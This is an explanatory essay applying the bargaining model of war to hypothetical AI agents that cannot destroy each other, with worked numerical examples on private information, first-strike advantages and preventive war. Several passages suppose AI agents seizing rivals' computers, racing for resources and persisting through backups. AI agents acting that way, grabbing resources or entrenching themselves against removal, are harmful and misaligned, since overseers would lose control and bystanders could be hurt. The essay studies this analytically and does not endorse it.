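# Whether rational bargaining makes conflict between indestructible AI agents pointless

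## The bargaining model of war and the claim that rational AIs would not fight

The bargaining theory of war is an account, from political science and economics, of why states and armed groups fight. It starts from the fact that fighting destroys things of value, so two enemies who could foresee how a war would end would both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. Theorists therefore treat war as a failed negotiation and look for what made it fail. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the theory to ask whether AI agents (programs that act on their own in pursuit of goals) would fight when their goals clash. Fighting looks especially wasteful between agents that cannot destroy each other, for example because each keeps copies of itself where the other cannot reach, since neither can hope to be rid of its rival.

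*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how far the bargaining model has displaced an older view of war as a means to some end that justified its cost. Scholars who held that view explained a war by finding the motive behind it. But motives were easy to find and hard to assess, and most pairs of states never fought, including some with real conflicts of interest. In the mid-1990s the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell began asking why states with a dispute fail to settle it. Widely used textbooks now teach their approach, and researchers apply it to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism as well as wars between states.

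Applied to AI, the theory can seem to show that rational agents would not fight. In a 2017 online discussion of how AI systems might come to trust one another, one participant predicted that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war. Another replied that war wastes resources and happens only when two agents hold different beliefs about how it would go, so at least one of them is mistaken. On this view, sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. If they could not work out who would win, they could commit to accepting the result of a simulated war or a fight over one percent of the universe.

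Another participant objected, citing Fearon's work, which gives two reasons rational parties might fight: private information and an inability to commit to a deal. The objector conceded that superintelligent agents might overcome the commitment problem, though nobody had shown that they would. The objector thought private information would be harder to overcome, because an agent that may have to fight has reason to exaggerate its strength. The objector also doubted that a superintelligence would have to be a single decision-maker. If one part of it could keep the gains of a war and leave the costs to another part, war might benefit the part that made the choice. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets that possibility aside, along with irrationality, to study the hardest case to explain, in which unified, rational actors bear all the costs of their own wars.

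### A stake of 100

Suppose A and B both want a stake worth 100 to each of them, and they can divide it in any proportions. If they fight, the winner takes it all. A has a 60 percent chance of winning, B has 40 percent, and both know this. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, win or lose.

Over many such wars, A would collect 60 on average and keep 50 after its losses from fighting. B would collect 40 and keep 30. The amounts they keep are their war values, meaning what each can expect from fighting. A will turn down any offer below 50, and B will turn down any offer below 30. B gets 30 when A gets 70, so every division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both sides better off than war. These divisions make up the bargaining range, which is 20 points wide because the two sides together save 20 by not fighting.

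The general version replaces the numbers with letters. Fearon sets the size of the stake at 1 and writes p for A's chance of winning, with a cost of cA to A and cB to B. A gets the whole stake with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its war value is p − cA. B wins with probability 1 − p, so its war value is 1 − p − cB. Now let x be the share that A receives in a peaceful deal, leaving 1 − x for B. A prefers the deal to war if

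x > p − cA,

and B prefers it if

1 − x > 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x < p + cB.

Both conditions hold for every x between p − cA and p + cB. This interval has width cA + cB, so it contains deals whenever fighting is costly to either side. Fearon calls war in this model a costly lottery because it is a gamble with known odds that is costly to enter. In his example, two parties are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

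The width of the bargaining range does not depend on A's chance of winning. If that chance rises from 60 to 90 percent, the range moves from 50–70 to 80–100, so A gets a better deal, but the range stays 20 points wide. Lake and Wan state more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

Fearon measures each side's cost of war relative to the value it places on the stake, so a side with little to gain has a high cost in the model even if the fighting would hardly hurt it. An agent that cares enormously about the stake has a cost near zero, which narrows the bargaining range to little more than the other side's cost. If both agents care that much, the range shrinks towards a single point, which it reaches only if both costs are zero.

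Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that a bargaining range exists. First, there must be one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the sides must be able to divide the stake finely enough to reach a split inside the range. Third, neither side may be risk-seeking, so each must like a sure half of the stake at least as much as a coin-flip for all of it. Risk aversion widens the range, because a cautious agent values the gamble of war at less than its average payoff. Fearon thinks that a risk-seeking leader would resemble a compulsive gambler, and that few leaders have been like that. The third assumption is more doubtful for AI agents, because their attitudes to risk depend on how people build them. An agent that valued only the whole stake would prefer A's 60 percent chance of winning it to a guaranteed 60 percent share.

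The essay *why war* uses the same kind of model but subtracts the cost of war from the winner's prize. It argues that if the model's assumptions guarantee a deal that both sides prefer to war, then at least one assumption must be false whenever war is a rational choice. The model therefore provides a list of assumptions to check when rational parties fight.

Under the rule from the online discussion, agents divide the resources in proportion to their odds of winning. Both agents prefer this division to war, because a share of p always lies between p − cA and p + cB. In the example, A gets 60 and B gets 40. But the model doesn't favor that division over others in the range. A would rather have 69 and B would rather hold A to 51, and both agents would also prefer either of those divisions to war. Two agents who agree on how a war would go can therefore still disagree over how to divide 20 points.

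### Why waste needs an explanation

War is only one of the things that hostile AI agents might do to each other, so from here on, conflict means any costly attempt to take something from another agent, to damage what it has or cares about, or to coerce it. A conflict is pointless, or what economists call inefficient, if it leaves both sides worse off than some available deal. A deal is available if the two sides could carry it out by both keeping to it. Every war in Fearon's model is inefficient, even one the winner is glad to have fought, because both sides would have preferred the same result without the costs. The exception is a war in which a party enjoys fighting for its own sake.

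The inefficiency puzzle is the question of why rational parties fight when some peaceful division would leave both better off. Fearon argues that several familiar explanations of war do not address this puzzle, including anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave this explanation its classic statement, that war occurs because nothing prevents it. AI agents that answered to no court would be in the same position as states. Fearon grants that anarchy makes force possible, but argues that it does not explain why either side would choose an option that leaves both worse off when they are equally free to make a deal.

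He makes a similar complaint about the argument that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain by it. In the example, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both do better by fighting than by getting nothing. But they could also divide the stakes 60 to 40, which would give each of them 10 more than fighting. An explanation of war has to account for why they did not settle on that division or another in the range.

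### Fearon's three explanations

Private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve and the other does not, can hide the bargaining range. If A believes it would win 80 percent of the time and B believes it would win 70 percent of the time, A demands at least 70 and B demands at least 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon does not think private information explains war by itself. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, each can infer that the other knows something it does not, and both would gain by sharing what they know. But each side has a motive to misstate what it knows. A side that exaggerates its strength or its willingness to fight may win a better deal, and a side that reveals its battle plans may lose the advantage they gave. In July 1914 Russian officials warned that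 Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warnings because they knew Russia had reason to bluff.

Commitment problems arise when both sides want a deal, but one would later gain by breaking it and nothing enforces the deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Fearon finds the same problem where attacking first brings a large military advantage, where the balance of power is about to shift, and where the disputed thing is itself a source of power, such as strategic territory. In these cases, each side has complete information and distrusts the other because it understands the other's motives. So an AI agent's ability to read another agent's goals would not by itself make the other's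 promises safe to rely on.

Indivisible stakes are those the sides cannot split. If only the whole stake can change hands in the example, the possible deals give A either 100 or nothing. Neither lies between 50 and 70, so whichever side would go without prefers to fight. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it often applies. Parties can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts among families. A lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of the whole stake would match the odds of the war without its costs. Fearon suspects that when states do not use such devices, domestic politics is usually the obstacle. Powell later traced the difficulty to the temptation of the lottery's loser to fight anyway,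 which makes it another commitment problem. In his abstract, Fearon names essentially two mechanisms that can explain war in rationalist terms, and indivisibility is not one of them.

### How rational agents end up in a fight that neither wants

The defender of the claim about AI held that rational agents go to war only if they disagree about the likely outcome. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had made a similar argument about states, writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon shows that war between rational agents does not require such a disagreement.

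Keep the stake of 100 and let both sides agree that A would win 60 percent of the time. A's cost of fighting is 10, as before. B's cost may be 10 or 30. B knows which, while A knows only that there is a 60 percent chance that it is 30. A now makes a single demand, which B can accept or answer with war. If B's cost is 10, B will let A have up to 70. If B's cost is 30, its war value is only 10, and it will let A have up to 90. A can demand 70 and get it for certain. Or A can demand 90, which works six times in ten and leads to war, worth 50 to A, the other four times:

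0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

Since 74 is more than 70, a rational A demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent chance of war. A has reasoned correctly, and the two sides never disagreed about who would win. Fearon proves more generally that if A cannot learn what B knows and A's own costs are not too large, then under very broad conditions A's best demand carries some risk of war.

B cannot solve this problem by talking. If A lowered its demand whenever B announced a cost of 10, B would announce 10 even if its true cost were 30, so A would learn nothing from the announcement. A signal is informative only if sending it has a downside that would make a weaker party hesitate. Mobilizing troops is one such signal, but it also raises the danger of war. Fearon concludes that rational states sometimes run a real risk of a war they would rather avoid to show that they are serious.

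Agents that hide nothing from each other can also end up fighting. Suppose that fighting again costs each side 10, and both know this, but whoever attacks first now has an advantage. A wins 75 percent of the time if it strikes first, 45 percent if B does, and 60 percent if both attack together. Suppose also that the two sides have agreed to divide the stake 60 to 40.

| What happens | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
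|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | no war | 60 | 40 |
| Only A strikes first | 75% | 65 | 15 |
| Only B strikes first | 45% | 35 | 45 |
| Both attack together | 60% | 50 | 30 |

Any war shrinks the total from 100 to 80, but A does better by attacking, whether or not B does. It gets 65 instead of 60 if B keeps the deal, and 50 instead of 35 if B attacks. B also does better by attacking, getting 45 instead of 40 if A keeps the deal and 30 instead of 15 if A attacks. So both attack, and they end up with 50 and 30 instead of 60 and 40.

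No other division would hold either. To keep A from attacking, a deal would have to give it 65, and to keep B from attacking, it would have to give B 45, for a total of 110. In Fearon's notation, no deal enforces itself if the gap between A's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when it strikes second exceeds cA + cB. Here the gap is 30 points and the costs total 20. Fearon doubts that many wars have begun in quite this way. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning like this. He thinks first-strike advantages usually contribute to war by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes bluffing and hidden information more likely to prevent one.

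### What the word "rational" includes

In the 2017 discussion, the defender of the claim argued that in cases like the one in the table, two agents that could bind themselves would commit to the 60 to 40 division, which would remove the temptation to strike. Someone remarked that this sounded like saying that rational agents never betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma (a game with the same structure as the table) as long as they can talk. The defender agreed, and explained that "sufficiently rational" meant a very high standard, closer to a mathematical ideal than to any human, and included the ability to make binding commitments.

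On that definition, the claim is nearly true by stipulation, at least for fights that arise from broken promises. Fearon uses "rational" more narrowly. His rational state weighs benefits, odds and costs and chooses what is best for itself, but this does not give it a court to enforce its treaties. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of markets, where traders rely on enforced property rights. Where enforcement is weak, each trader has to assume that the other will exploit the gap, so they settle for less than the best possible bargain. More intelligence on both sides does not change this unless it also gives them a way to bind themselves to their promises. AI agents may well have better ways of doing that than states do, but that claim needs its own evidence about what machines can build and verify.

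Binding promises do not solve the problem of private information so easily. The defender proposed that B could commit in advance to give A a larger share if A proved some hidden advantage. The objector suspected that a lack of information bad enough to make agents fight might also make them refuse to sign such an agreement. The example with the unknown cost gives this suspicion some support. If B's cost is 10, it gets 30 by proving its cost and accepting a demand of 70, and an average of 30 by keeping quiet and fighting. A would get everything saved by avoiding the fight.

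## What changes in the model when neither side can be destroyed

In the example with a stake of 100, neither side risked destruction. The loser went without the prize, and the calculation did not include what happened to it afterwards. In many models of war, however, the loser is destroyed, and some reasons for fighting depend on that outcome.

A software agent might be much harder to remove than an army or a government, because computers can copy it exactly and store backups in many places. A rival that wrecked one machine would destroy only the copy running there. People control the hardware that today's agents run on and can shut an agent down or delete it, so the assumption examined here concerns only what two agents can do to each other.

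A copy also needs a computer to run on. An agent that lost all its computers to a rival might survive as a stored file but be unable to do anything. How much an agent gains from being indestructible therefore depends on what else it can lose.

### Three grades of safety

Under secure survival, neither agent can destroy the other, but each can take or damage what the other holds or cares about. Most of the usual aims of war therefore remain. An agent could fight to seize computers, money or territory, or do damage until its rival gave way. It could also fight a small battle to find out how a larger one would go.

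Secure holdings protect each agent's existence and what it already has. But two agents with impregnable data centers might still compete for a site where nobody has built yet. Each might also care about things outside its data centers, such as a group of people or a forest, which the other could harm or threaten to harm.

Under full invulnerability, neither agent can take or damage anything that the other has or cares about. Few agents would meet this condition. An agent that wanted to reduce disease everywhere could not shield what it cares about from the other agent. Two agents that want the same unclaimed resource also do not meet it, because either can take the resource first.

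| What fighting could achieve | Secure survival | Secure holdings | Full invulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the rival | No | No | No |
| Taking what the rival holds | Yes | No | No |
| Damaging what the rival values | Yes | Only outside its holdings | No |
| Taking unclaimed resources first | Yes | Yes | Only if the rival does not want them |
| Extracting concessions | Yes | Yes, through threats to outside things | No |
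| Testing the rival's strength | Yes | Yes, where strength decides who gets unclaimed things | No, since strength decides nothing |

Secure holdings can make competition for unclaimed resources fiercer, because nobody can win back what a rival has already claimed. Suppose A and B could wait and divide an unclaimed 100 equally. If only one rushes, it spends 5 to claim 75, which leaves it with 70 and the other with 25. If both rush, each spends 5 to claim 50 and ends up with 45. Rushing is better for A whatever B does (70 instead of 50, or 45 instead of 25), and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush, and each ends up with 5 less than if both had waited. Neither has taken anything from the other, so the race may not count as conflict, but it wastes resources for the same reason as the surprise attacks in the earlier table.

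### A war that both sides survive

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a costly lottery that ends with one side gone. Two states dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it and eliminates B with probability p, or else B eliminates A, and the war destroys a fraction d of the territory's value either way. A's value for war is then

p(1 − d) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − d).

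The zero is what A gets when it no longer exists. In the 2014 lecture notes *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev similarly assumes that the winner absorbs the loser's entire territory.

Powell also describes a version in which the parties divide a flow of benefits, such as the yearly income from a territory, and value later benefits somewhat less than earlier ones. If each year counts for 95 percent as much as the year before, a flow of 100 a year is worth 2,000 today. A war that permanently destroys a fifth of the flow removes 400 of that value, and the winner collects the remaining 1,600.

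A flow makes it easy to replace the elimination ending, because two surviving agents can go on sharing what is left. Let w be the fraction of the remaining flow that the winner ends up with, so that the loser keeps 1 − w. A's average share of what remains is

s = pw + (1 − p)(1 − w).

War is worth s(1 − d) of the original flow to A and (1 − s)(1 − d) to B. These shares add up to 1 − d, so the two sides together save d by not fighting. Both prefer to war any peaceful division that gives A more than s(1 − d) and less than s(1 − d) + d. This bargaining range has width d whatever the value of w.

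Setting w to 1 gives Powell's lottery. With A's chance of winning at 60 percent and a fifth of the flow at risk, war is worth 48 a year to A and 32 to B, so the bargaining range for A's share is 48 to 68. If the winner instead takes three quarters of what remains, A's average share falls to 55 percent. War is then worth 44 to A and 36 to B, and the range is 44 to 64. The weaker side gets better terms because it loses less if defeated. If the winner could take only half, A's odds would not matter, because every war would end in an equal split of a smaller flow.

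Survival does not make war any more or less wasteful in this model, so the inefficiency puzzle remains. It need not change the payoffs either, because an agent that survives with nothing gets zero, just as an eliminated state does. But survival may change what happens after the war, because a surviving loser might recover and the winner has to allow for that.

### Reasons to fight that depend on getting rid of the rival

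The simple bargaining model leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell points out that each side often has to keep paying for the forces that deter the other. A state may then prefer to fight once and, if it wins, stop paying. In a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Slantchev lists costly peace as one of three broad reasons why states fail to reach a deal.

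Suppose A and B each receive 50 a year and spend 15 of it on defense, leaving 35 to use. Each would have an even chance of winning a war that permanently destroyed a fifth of their combined income. If the war eliminated the loser, the winner would have 80 a year and no one left to guard against. Fighting would then be worth 40 a year on average to each side, which is more than 35, so two patient agents would both rather fight. Under Powell's condition, when neither side gains from being the attacker, at least one state prefers war if war destroys less than the two states together spend on defense. Here war destroys 20 a year and defense takes 30.

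If the loser instead survives with a quarter of what remains, the winner has 60 a year and the loser 20. If both keep spending 15 on defense, they have 45 and 5 left. The average is 25, less than the 35 that each has in peace. War is no longer attractive because it doesn't end the spending on defense.

Secure survival removes this reason for war only if the loser keeps, or could regain, some means of threatening the winner. If the winner could take everything and then keep the loser helpless for 3 a year, it would have 77 left to use. An even chance of that is worth 38.5, enough to make fighting worthwhile again. An agent that existed only as a backup with no computer to run on would give its rival little reason to keep arming, at least until it found a computer.

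Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, identifies another motive of this kind. In a model where two parties bargain over two periods, a strong party goes to war to crush a weaker one so that it will not have to make concessions later. It is optimistic because it hopes its enemy cannot survive the initial battle, and it loses that hope if both sides know the enemy will survive. A strong agent might still try to cripple a weaker one, but it would have to expect to bargain with it again. Preventive war is a harder case, because a side that expects to grow weaker may gain from locking in a division now even if its rival survives.

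### Disarming an opponent and influencing it

Fighting need not aim to finish off the opponent. The political scientist Harrison Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) distinguishes two things a costly lottery can represent, according to Wikisum's *Wagner*, graduate students' notes that quote the article at length. It can represent a purely military contest that goes on until one side can no longer fight, or the two sides' prewar expectations about the terms of an eventual settlement and the costs of reaching it. In the second case, the sides keep bargaining while they fight.

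Wagner took the distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who separated "absolute war", meant to disarm the enemy, from the more limited wars that states usually fight. In a limited war, an operation may change what the enemy expects from further fighting even if it does little to defeat them. Wagner compares such fighting to an experiment that tests the two sides' conflicting predictions about how a fight to the finish would end.

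Even if two agents cannot destroy each other, one may be able to disarm the other by taking its computers and money, leaving every copy of it intact but unable to fight. They can therefore still fight to the finish, which here means until one side is disarmed. Both sides can learn from limited fighting how such a fight would go, and settle on terms that reflect what they learn.

If neither agent can disarm the other, fighting cannot reveal who would eventually win, because neither side can. In Wagner's model, a side's payoff from absolute war depends on the value of winning and of losing, the odds, the chance that the loser will have been disarmed by a given date, and the cost of each period of fighting. If the chance of disarmament is zero, victory and defeat never arrive, and only the costs of fighting remain. An agent could still fight to influence its opponent, but it could demonstrate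 only its ability to impose and bear costs. Whether the ability to impose costs can lead to war between fully informed agents is a separate problem with its own formal answer.

### Why safer agents may have less to save by agreeing

In the models above, an eliminated side gets zero, as if it had merely lost the stake. Most parties value their own existence more than that. Suppose that A and B each value survival at 500, on top of whatever share they get of the disputed 100, and that the loser of a war is destroyed. With the original odds and fighting costs of 10 each, A's value for war is

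0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 500 − 10 = −150,

and B's is −270. Each would rather hand over the whole 100 than fight, so the bargaining range covers every possible division. Slantchev makes the general point that if war is costly enough for both sides, any peace is better than fighting. He adds that this leaves the model struggling to explain very destructive wars.

Without the risk of destruction, the war values return to 50 and 30, and the range covers divisions that give A between 50 and 70. Secure agents might each lose only 2 by fighting if their equipment is cheap to replace and no one they care about is in danger. The range then shrinks to between 58 and 62. For cautious agents, it narrows further if the loser keeps a quarter of the flow, because war is then less risky.

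A range of 4 points still contains deals, and two agents that knew everything relevant could find one. But a narrow range makes other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome. Suppose A thinks it would win 65 percent of the time, while B puts A's chance at 55 percent. With costs of 10 each, A will accept anything above 55 and B will let A have anything below 65, so they can settle. With costs of 2 each, A insists on at least 63 and B will go no higher than 57. In general, a deal is possible if the agents' estimates differ by no more than their combined costs. Low costs also make first-strike advantages more dangerous. With costs of 2 each, an advantage of 5 points is enough to leave no peaceful division that holds.

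Safety can also widen the bargaining range relative to the prize, because it can shrink the prize as well as the cost of fighting. Suppose fighting costs each side 4. If the whole 100 is open to capture, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 56 and 64 to fighting, a range equal to 8 percent of the prize. If the agents' holdings are secure and only an unclaimed 10 is in dispute, war is worth 2 to A and nothing to B. Both then prefer any division that gives A between 2 and 10, a range equal to 80 percent of the prize. Secure survival alone can therefore be more dangerous than secure holdings, because everything the agents own is still open to capture.

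A wide bargaining range does not guarantee peace either. When each side would rather surrender the whole stake than fight, each can hope to frighten the other into surrendering, and both may hold out too long. Removing the risk of destruction would weaken such threats, but by making fighting less harmful it would also make smaller threats more believable, so the overall effect on the chance of conflict is uncertain.

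### When threats have no force

In the ordinary model, a side can use the threat of war to change a division it dislikes. Suppose A holds 80 of the 100 and B holds 20. If A's value for war is 50 and B's is 30, B would rather fight than accept this division, and A would rather give up 10 than fight. Slantchev shows that at most one side can be dissatisfied in this way. If B's value for war exceeds what B has, A's value for war must be less than what A has.

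Full invulnerability removes B's leverage. If B attacks, it takes nothing and damages nothing, but it still bears the cost of attacking. If that cost is 10, B ends up with 10 instead of 20, while A keeps 80 either way. B therefore has no reason to carry out its threat, and A has no reason to fear it. More generally, let A hold a share q and B hold 1 − q, and let cA and cB be their costs of fighting. The value of fighting is q − cA for A and 1 − q − cB for B. Neither agent can gain by fighting, and each loses if its own cost is above zero.

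Slantchev points out that even a side certain to lose an ordinary war has some leverage. If A is sure to win the whole 100 but would lose 10 in the fighting, it would rather accept 91 without a fight. B can therefore hold out for up to 10, the loss it can inflict on A. B can inflict no losses on an invulnerable opponent, so this leverage also falls to zero.

The argument depends on both agents knowing that neither can be destroyed. An agent that wrongly believed its rival had a weakness might still waste resources looking for it. Two invulnerable agents could also fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, describes bargaining failures that range from a buyer and seller missing a trade that would benefit both, because they don't know how much the other values the good, to costly conflict between agents unsure of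 each other's capabilities and goals. Full invulnerability, if both agents know of it, rules out the costly conflict but not the missed trade.

### Hart on creatures that cannot hurt each other

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a similar change to human beings to explain why every society has certain rules. *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, starts from the modest assumption that people want to survive, then lists plain facts about them that give any legal system reason to include these rules. One is that people are vulnerable to bodily attack. Hart notes that this could have been otherwise, since some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own species. If people became invulnerable to each other, one obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

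Another of Hart's facts is that resources are limited, since the food, clothes and shelter people need are scarce and take work to produce. People therefore need some form of property, because nobody can raise a crop on land that others may enter and strip at will. They also divide their labor and exchange what they make, often at different times, so they need binding promises. None of this depends on their ability to kill each other. A shelled creature that had to grow its food would still need rules about property and promises, but not a rule against murder.

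Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, had already imagined the more extreme case, in which people have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and can extract their food from the air. They would not need rules against violence or rules of property as we do. They come close to full invulnerability, since nobody can hurt them and they do not compete for what they need. Agents with secure survival resemble shelled creatures that still have to farm, since they may still compete for resources.

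Indestructibility would also change how rules are enforced. Hart argues that rules need sanctions because some people would otherwise enjoy the benefits of the rules while breaking them, and that sanctions work only because no one is vastly stronger than everyone else. Nobody could threaten an indestructible agent with death, but if its survival alone were secure, others could still punish it by taking its property. If its holdings were secure too, they could punish it only by harming other things it cares about, keeping it away from unclaimed resources or refusing to deal with it.

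## Shifting power and preventive war without elimination

A side that expects its rival to grow stronger has a reason to fight even if it cannot destroy the rival. By fighting while it still has the advantage, it may secure a share of future benefits that later changes in power cannot undo. Theorists call this a preventive war. Whether indestructible agents would fight one depends on how much the winner gains and how long the gains last.

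Suppose A and B divide 100 a year. A war between them would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. A would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 percent chance from next year on. If they fight now, B can expect 70 percent of 80, which is 56 a year, and A can expect 24. Both would do better under a deal that gave B 60 a year and A 40. Next year, though, A could expect 56 a year from fighting, so it would demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 44.

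A could compensate B in advance, but the most it can give B in the first year is the whole 100. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the year before, 100 now and 44 a year afterwards is worth 936 to B, while fighting now is worth 1,120. B therefore fights, although A would gladly have promised it 60 a year. A may intend to keep that promise, but nothing will hold A to it once A is stronger.

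### How large a shift leads to war

Powell generalizes this reasoning into a condition for war between parties that hide nothing from each other. Let the yearly flow be 1, and let each year count δ times as much as the year before, so the whole flow is worth V = 1/(1 − δ) today. Let a₀ and b₀ be the amounts A and B could lock in by fighting this year, and let a₁ be the larger amount A could lock in by fighting next year.

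B will keep the peace only if that gives it at least b₀. This year, A can give B no more than the whole flow, which is 1. From next year on, A can secure a₁ by fighting, so the most it can credibly leave for B is V − a₁. Since that comes a year later, it is worth δ(V − a₁) today. B therefore fights if

b₀ > 1 + δ(V − a₁).

The value of the whole flow is this year's 1 plus the value of everything later, so V = 1 + δV. The right-hand side is therefore equal to V − δa₁. Rearranging and subtracting a₀ from both sides gives the inefficiency condition:

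δa₁ − a₀ > V − (a₀ + b₀).

If the amount A can lock in grows from one year to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting this year, A cannot credibly offer B enough to make waiting worthwhile.

To apply this to war, let p be A's chance of winning now, p + Δ its chance next year, and d the fraction of the flow that war destroys. Then a₀ = p(1 − d)V, b₀ = (1 − p)(1 − d)V and a₁ = (p + Δ)(1 − d)V. The savings from peace come to dV. For very patient agents, δ is close to 1, and the condition becomes

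Δ(1 − d) > d.

In the example, Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2. Since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2, B fights. At this level of destruction, any shift of more than 25 points would be enough to make B fight. If war destroyed only 2 percent of the flow, a shift of just over 2 points would be enough, so smaller changes in power can lead to war when fighting destroys less. B must also be patient, and in the example it fights only if it values each year at more than about 79 percent of the year before.

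### Preventive and preemptive war

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) distinguishes preemptive war, which a side starts because it expects the other to attack at any moment, from preventive war, which aims to stop a rival from developing the ability to attack. The surprise attacks in the earlier first-strike example were preemptive.

Powell shows that the same condition covers wars caused by shifting power and wars caused by first-strike advantages. A side that bargains instead of striking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which worsens the bargaining side's odds just as a shift in the balance of power would. If A wins with probability p + f when it attacks and p − f when B does, and war destroys a fraction d of the stake, patient sides are sure to fight when 2f(1 − d) > d. In the first-strike example, 2f was 0.3 and d was 0.2, so the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24,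 which again exceeds 0.2.

Abbink and colleagues tested the theory of preventive war on students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or start a fight over all 20 tokens, which cost each player 5. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 percent in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 that the rising player could offer in the first stage, so theory predicted war. In a second version, the declining player's first-stage chance was 70 percent, so fighting was worth only 9 tokens and theory predicted peace. In a third, the computer enforced rising players' promises about the second stage, which should also have prevented war.

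Declining players started a war in 56.6 percent of games in the first version, 41.0 percent in the second and 44.3 percent in the third. Behavior changed in the expected direction, but far less than the theory implies. Rising players behaved much as the theory predicts once they had the advantage. In the first version, those who reached the second stage offered an average of less than half a token out of 10. But a fight ended the game and decided both stages, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when the loser can recover.

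### If the loser survives and recovers

The condition Δ(1 − d) > d assumes that the winner takes everything and keeps it forever. An indestructible rival might keep part of what it had, or later win back what it lost.

Suppose again that the winner ends up with a fraction w of what remains and the loser keeps the rest. A shift of Δ in the odds then changes A's average share by only Δ(2w − 1), so war requires

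Δ(2w − 1)(1 − d) > d.

If the winner takes three quarters, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is less than 0.2, so the same shift no longer leads to war. B could expect 48 a year from fighting now, but A would leave B up to 52 a year even after growing stronger. With these numbers, B fights only if the winner would take more than about 81 percent.

How long the gains last also matters. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that in the earlier winner-take-all war, both the gains and the damage last only T years. After that, the flow returns to 100, and the two sides divide it according to the new balance of power, in which A wins 70 percent of the time.

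If B fights, it expects 56 a year for T years, or 56T in all. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 100 in the first year and 44 in each of the other T − 1 years:

100 + 44(T − 1) = 56 + 44T.

After year T, B gets 44 a year either way, so later years do not affect its choice. With little discounting, B gains by fighting only if 56T > 56 + 44T, or

12T > 56.

If the yearly flow is set to 1 instead of 100, the condition becomes 0.12T > 0.56. T must then be greater than 4.67, so the gains must last at least five years. The table shows how much A would have to concede in the first year to make peace as good for B as war.

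| Years the result of war lasts | B's total from fighting | What A must concede in the first year | Can A afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | Yes |
| 2 | 112 | 68 | Yes |
| 3 | 168 | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | 224 | 92 | Yes |
| 5 | 280 | 104 | No, it has only 100 |

For other values, B fights if

T[Δ(1 − d) − d] > (p + Δ)(1 − d).

The expression in square brackets is the margin by which the shift in power passes the test for a permanent war. If that margin is zero or negative, no preventive war is worthwhile, however long its results last. With a wider margin, the gains don't have to last as long. If war destroyed only 2 percent of the flow, two years would be enough. With discounting, the gains have to last slightly longer. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the year before, they have to last six years instead of five in the original example.

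For AI agents, T would depend mostly on how fast the loser could rebuild. An agent with backups in many places would keep its knowledge and skills even if it lost its computers, and could resume its growth as soon as it found new ones. If the loser could do that within a year or two, a preventive war would be worth fighting only if it destroyed very little.

### Can a war be worth fighting if it settles nothing?

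Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that preventive war does not solve the commitment problem that is supposed to cause it unless it eliminates one of the sides. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total military victory. If the commitment problem outlasts the fighting, they argue, both sides have fought for nothing. And if they can make peace while the problem remains, it is hard to see how it could have caused the war.

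The calculation above partly answers this objection. If the gains last ten years, B expects 560 from fighting and at most 496 from peace, even though the war only postpones B's decline and A is as strong in year eleven as it would have been without the war. Peace is possible in year eleven because A's power has stopped growing, so B has no further decline to prevent. If the gains last less than five years, the objection holds and the war is pointless.

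Leventoğlu and Slantchev offer a different answer, using a model of surprise attack rather than of a growing rival. Two players dispute a prize, and each also has its own resources. In every period they can agree to redivide everything, and then each decides whether to attack without seeing the other's choice. A battle costs both sides resources and may cause one of them to collapse, and the survivor then takes all that is left. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse. In their numerical example, the prize is worth 12, each side starts with 30, each battle costs each side 1, and a battle has an 18 percent chance of ending in a collapse. If neither side collapses, the players fight 12 battles and make peace in period 13.

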